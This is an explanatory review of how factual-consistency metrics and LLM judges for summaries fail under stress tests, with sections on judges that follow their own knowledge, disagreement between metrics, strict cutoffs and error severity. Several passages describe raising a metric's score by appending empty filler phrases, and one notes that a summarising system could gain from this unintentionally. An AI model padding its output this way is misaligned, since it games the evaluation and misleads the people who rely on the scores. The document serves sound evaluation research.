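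Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would stop added phrases from raising a summary's score, as long as the metric scores each sentence separately. In the MiniCheck example, the score would stay at 0.005. But a single mistakenly low sentence score would then lower the score of the whole summary. If the metric wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, about 40% of fully consistent ten-sentence summaries would get a low score. Using the lowest score also wouldn't help when someone submits the phrase on its own.

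### The objection that the inputs are unusual

These metrics are trained on ordinary claims and summaries, so their behaviour on odd fragments may be a poor guide to how they perform in normal use. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers implicitly present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary, and that it is unclear which inputs would count as normal for such a tool.

Their reply is more convincing for phrases added to a summary than for phrases used alone. Few people would submit "the document discusses" as a whole summary, and a reader would reject it at once. But the phrase's word pairs came from real summaries with high scores, and adding a sentence is easy. A system that often writes such sentences could gain an advantage even if its developers never meant to game the metric.

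Unfamiliar inputs may well explain some of the failures, and more training can fix particular ones. Chen and colleagues added 34,912 edited examples to FactCC's training data. Its accuracy on the antonym test was then 80%, compared with 9% for a version trained without those examples, and its accuracy on unedited summaries stayed at 88%. But the same rules produced the training and test examples, so this result does not show that the retrained metric would resist a new kind of edit or an empty phrase.

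## Choosing a metric and reading its scores

ChatGPT-DA, the LLM judge, was the most robust metric in the tests with edits and added phrases, which is a reason to choose it. However, it may score a summary against its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training, instead of against the document.

### Testing whether the judge relies on the source

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of factual claims from Wikipedia. Each true claim has a false counterpart with one detail swapped, and each false claim comes with an altered document that supports it. Models train heavily on Wikipedia, so the judge had probably learned the true versions. The documents and claims combine into four conditions:

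| Condition | Document | Summary | Supported by the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | True | True | Yes |
| b | Altered | False | Yes |
| c | True | False | No |
| d | Altered | True | No |

A judge that relied only on the document would give supported summaries the same high scores, and unsupported ones the same low scores, whether the document was true or altered. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap in scores between supported and unsupported summaries was smaller for altered documents (p < 0.001). The judge also scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases with altered documents, compared with 0.2% with true ones.

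Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that GPT models "often default to their parametric knowledge" when a document contradicts it. "Often" is too strong for these figures, because in about 97% of cases the unsupported summary did not score higher than the supported one. The low p-value means the narrowing is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the narrowing is large.

Counting reversals, where the unsupported summary outscores the supported one, can understate the problem for anyone who uses a cutoff. Suppose a judge gives a supported summary 45 out of 100 because it contradicts common knowledge, and gives the unsupported one 20. The order is right, but a cutoff of 50 would reject the supported summary too.

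The experiment used only one small model and one prompt, and the word "untrue" in the prompt may have encouraged the judge to use outside knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace did not run the specialized metrics on ConflictBank, so the result is no reason to prefer MiniCheck or AlignScore for such documents.

### Newer judges

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 LLM judges on a simpler task, grading an answer to a question against a reference answer. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, so the judge should accept answers that match the new reference and reject the others. The table gives accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, where guessing would give 50%.

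| | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the judges had their largest drops on these science questions. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets.

The judges failed mainly by rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. When Lee and colleagues instead used a judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could do the task, but failed because the reference conflicted with their prior knowledge. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites a related finding that the best judges did better with no instructions or scoring guide.

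Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. With plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the science questions. A reference answer alone also gives a judge less evidence than a whole document that supports the altered fact, so these drops may be larger than those for summaries.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested more recent judges. Nine language models turned structured facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some of the facts were true, some false, and some involved invented names. The researchers rated 648 of the texts by hand, from 1 to 5, for faithfulness to the input.

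Their main judge, Kimi K3, scored texts higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points when the input was true and by 0.16 when it was false. The difference of about 0.19 points is a mild bias toward texts based on true facts.

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. On 108 texts that the researchers had not used to tune the prompt, agreement with the human labels (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.76 for Claude Opus 5, 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. On the full set, Kimi K3 scored texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have concluded that the writing models had much more trouble with false input.

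These results suggest that the best recent judges follow the source much more closely than GPT-4o did. But neither study used summaries of documents, so someone would have to repeat the ConflictBank test with current models to find out whether the same is true for summaries.

### Metrics with similar accuracy can disagree

Godbole and Jia compared two prompted GPT models with three versions of MiniCheck. Their data came from LLM-AggreFact, which Ramprasad and Wallace also used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

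The two best metrics, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 77.4% and 76.2%, but they often flagged different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia divided the 11 datasets into 14 sets. On five of these, the two metrics agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

Metrics with the same accuracy can give very different estimates of how many claims are unsupported. On one set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. A statement such as "8% of this system's claims are hallucinations" therefore means little unless someone has checked the metric on similar texts.

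Rankings of systems were more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of system pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%, but each mistake was either missing a significant difference or finding one that the human labels did not show. When the human labels showed that one system was significantly better, no metric scored the other significantly higher.

In summaries and long answers, the five metrics detected only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. All five, including the GPT models, were biased against paraphrase, so an LLM judge that withstands harmless edits may still favor copied wording. But heavily reworded claims may be harder to check, so this is weaker evidence of bias than an experiment that changes only the wording.

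The evidence on distant passages is stronger because Godbole and Jia changed only whether the document was split. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents cut into pieces of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). When the words that matched a claim were spread over several pieces, cutting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of 11 datasets. The rate of the opposite change was always below 5%.

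### Results on dialogue, question answering and hard summaries

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of metric on four dialogue and question-answering datasets, with responses from 37 language models. They compared the metrics with human labels on five subsets of the data. GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average score, 0.74, which supports Ramprasad and Wallace's preference for an LLM judge. The size of its lead is uncertain, because Kulkarni and colleagues used one accuracy measure for yes-or-no metrics such as GPT-4 and another for graded ones.

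UniEval's consistency score averaged 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Yet Mujahid and colleagues had found that UniEval and MiniCheck were the metrics most robust to harmless edits in summaries of long documents.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found a case where agreement between metrics was misleading. On two subsets where most responses contained hallucinations, UniEval and another metric labelled every response a hallucination. Their labels therefore matched those of better metrics on most responses, even though they didn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

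Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, concentrated on hard summaries. They collected 750 summaries by ten language models, mostly ones on which existing detectors disagreed, and had experts label them. Balanced accuracy was low for every detector:

| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3% |
| o1-mini | 61.2% |
| TruLens | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% |
| MiniCheck (best of three versions) | 55.2% |
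| AlignScore (larger version) | 52.0% |

These figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary texts. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases is always 50%. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it was one of the detectors that Bao and colleagues used to choose the summaries. MiniCheck and AlignScore did no better, even though they weren't used to choose them.

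RAGAS and TruLens split a summary into claims or sentences before checking it. With GPT-4o as the model in each case, RAGAS did six points better than a single prompt about the whole summary. This is a reason to have an LLM judge check claims one at a time, as long as the user doesn't average the results, which would let empty phrases raise the score again.

### Reasoning and strict cutoffs

In both Lee and colleagues' tests and *FaithBench*, models that reason before answering did better than similar models that do not. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared judges with reasoning on and off at detecting hallucinations and unsafe text. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but it usually lowered the share of problems detected when the cutoff allowed only 1% false alarms.

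A Llama model trained to detect hallucinations caught 82.9% of them with reasoning at its default cutoff, but it also flagged 17.3% of faithful answers. With a stricter cutoff that limited these false alarms to 1%, it caught 35.4% of hallucinations. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts get scores as extreme as correct ones, and a stricter cutoff can no longer separate them.

One exception was the reasoning model QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19. It caught 70.6% of hallucinations at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised the share caught to 79.2%.

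A judge's results at a strict cutoff also depend on how it gives its score. In the unsafe-text tests without reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of cases at the 1% limit when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, but only 10.0% when they used its written confidence score from 0 to 100. Written scores cluster on a few values, which makes it hard to set a precise cutoff. ChatGPT-DA also writes out a score from 0 to 100, so its good AUC doesn't guarantee good results at a strict cutoff.

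### How serious the errors are

All these accuracy figures depend on what counts as an error. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects that almost all academic work treats hallucination as binary, although users and readers care about more than that.

*FaithBench* shows how much this can matter. Its annotators separated "benign" hallucinations, which the source doesn't support but readers would accept, from "questionable" and "unwanted" ones. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that contain hallucinations and the model's rank among the ten.

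| | Unwanted only | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 61% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 83% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6th) | 69% (4th) |

Each model wrote only 75 summaries, so the four-point difference between the first two models in the "unwanted" column amounts to three summaries. The change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is larger. In 16 of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition.

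Wallace's 2026 slides include a manuscript that measures severity in more detail, *More Benign Errors are Better than A Few Severe Ones*, which the slides show as an anonymous conference submission. In this scheme, annotators rate each hallucinated passage on three scales:

- **Verifiability**: whether the source contradicts the passage or merely doesn't confirm it.
- **Plausibility**: whether the passage is a reasonable inference from general knowledge.
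- **Innocuity**: how harmless the passage is.

Severity ratings changed the ranking of some models. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than Gemini, but its errors were more plausible and less harmful. Most existing metrics correlated weakly with the severity ratings. LLM judges matched the ratings well but marked too many passages as hallucinations.

The scheme's plausibility scale treats plausible errors as less severe, but readers are also less likely to notice them. A slightly wrong drug dose is more plausible than an absurd one, and probably more dangerous. For medical or legal texts, it therefore makes sense to report the three ratings separately rather than combine them.

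### Wallace's talk on systematic reviews

Wallace discussed these problems on 1 May 2026 in a webinar for the National Academies' series *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2026). The series concerns new standards for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a medical question. On the closing slide, Wallace called factuality "slippery" and hard to judge or measure reliably, and warned that reasonable-looking evaluations can be "brittle" under stress tests. Wallace also wrote that AI systems are changing very fast and that harnesses, the software and prompts around a model, matter a lot.

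The slides also include a narrower check for medical summaries, in which a model determines whether a summary reports that a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no difference, and compares this with a reference summary. The model classified two differently worded summaries about magnesium sulphate and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as both reporting a significant decrease.

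Such a check covers only the main finding, so filler does not affect it. Ramprasad and Wallace similarly call for metrics that prioritize a summary's core content. But these checks also make mistakes. A related model, which classified only whether a text reported a significant effect, was correct on 68.6% of human-written review summaries.

### Six steps for testing a metric

Ramprasad and Wallace's recommendations are mainly for people who build benchmarks and metrics. Someone choosing a metric can use the same ideas on a smaller scale, starting with Godbole and Jia's advice to validate the metric on the data it will be used on.

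1. Label a sample of your own texts, drawn from several systems, and report separately how many supported and unsupported texts the metric gets right. This catches metrics that work on benchmarks but not on your material. The sample needs enough errors: if a metric detects 80 of 100 inconsistent texts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, but with 25 such texts it is about 16. The labels also help in setting a cutoff. In one of Godbole and Jia's tests, a cutoff chosen to match the labelled error rate of one system reduced the average misestimate for five others from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points. A cutoff chosen for the best balanced accuracy increased it to 20.2.

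2. Include hard cases, especially faithful paraphrases, copied sentences with one wrong detail, and claims that combine distant parts of the source. These reveal a reliance on word overlap and problems with long documents. Have two people label each case, because a wrong label can make an easy text look hard.

3. Correct some real errors, make harmless edits to the same texts, and compare the changes in score. A metric that responds as much to rewording as to corrections will reward style. Check the edits by hand, particularly those that add a negation, and look at individual changes as well as the average.

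4. Append filler to summaries that contain errors. Besides "the document discusses", Ramprasad and Wallace tried a sentence saying that "understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach". If the score rises, look at the scores for individual sentences to see whether averaging is the cause.

5. Use documents that contradict common knowledge. Change a well-known fact throughout a document, then score one summary that follows the document and one that gives the real fact. This catches judges that rely on what they already know. It matters most for fiction, misinformation and recently updated facts, such as a new medical guideline. Repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

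6. Report how severe the errors are as well as how many there are. At a minimum, count contradictions of the source separately from harmless additions. This catches rankings that penalize a system for helpful explanations, or that favour one with few but dangerous errors.
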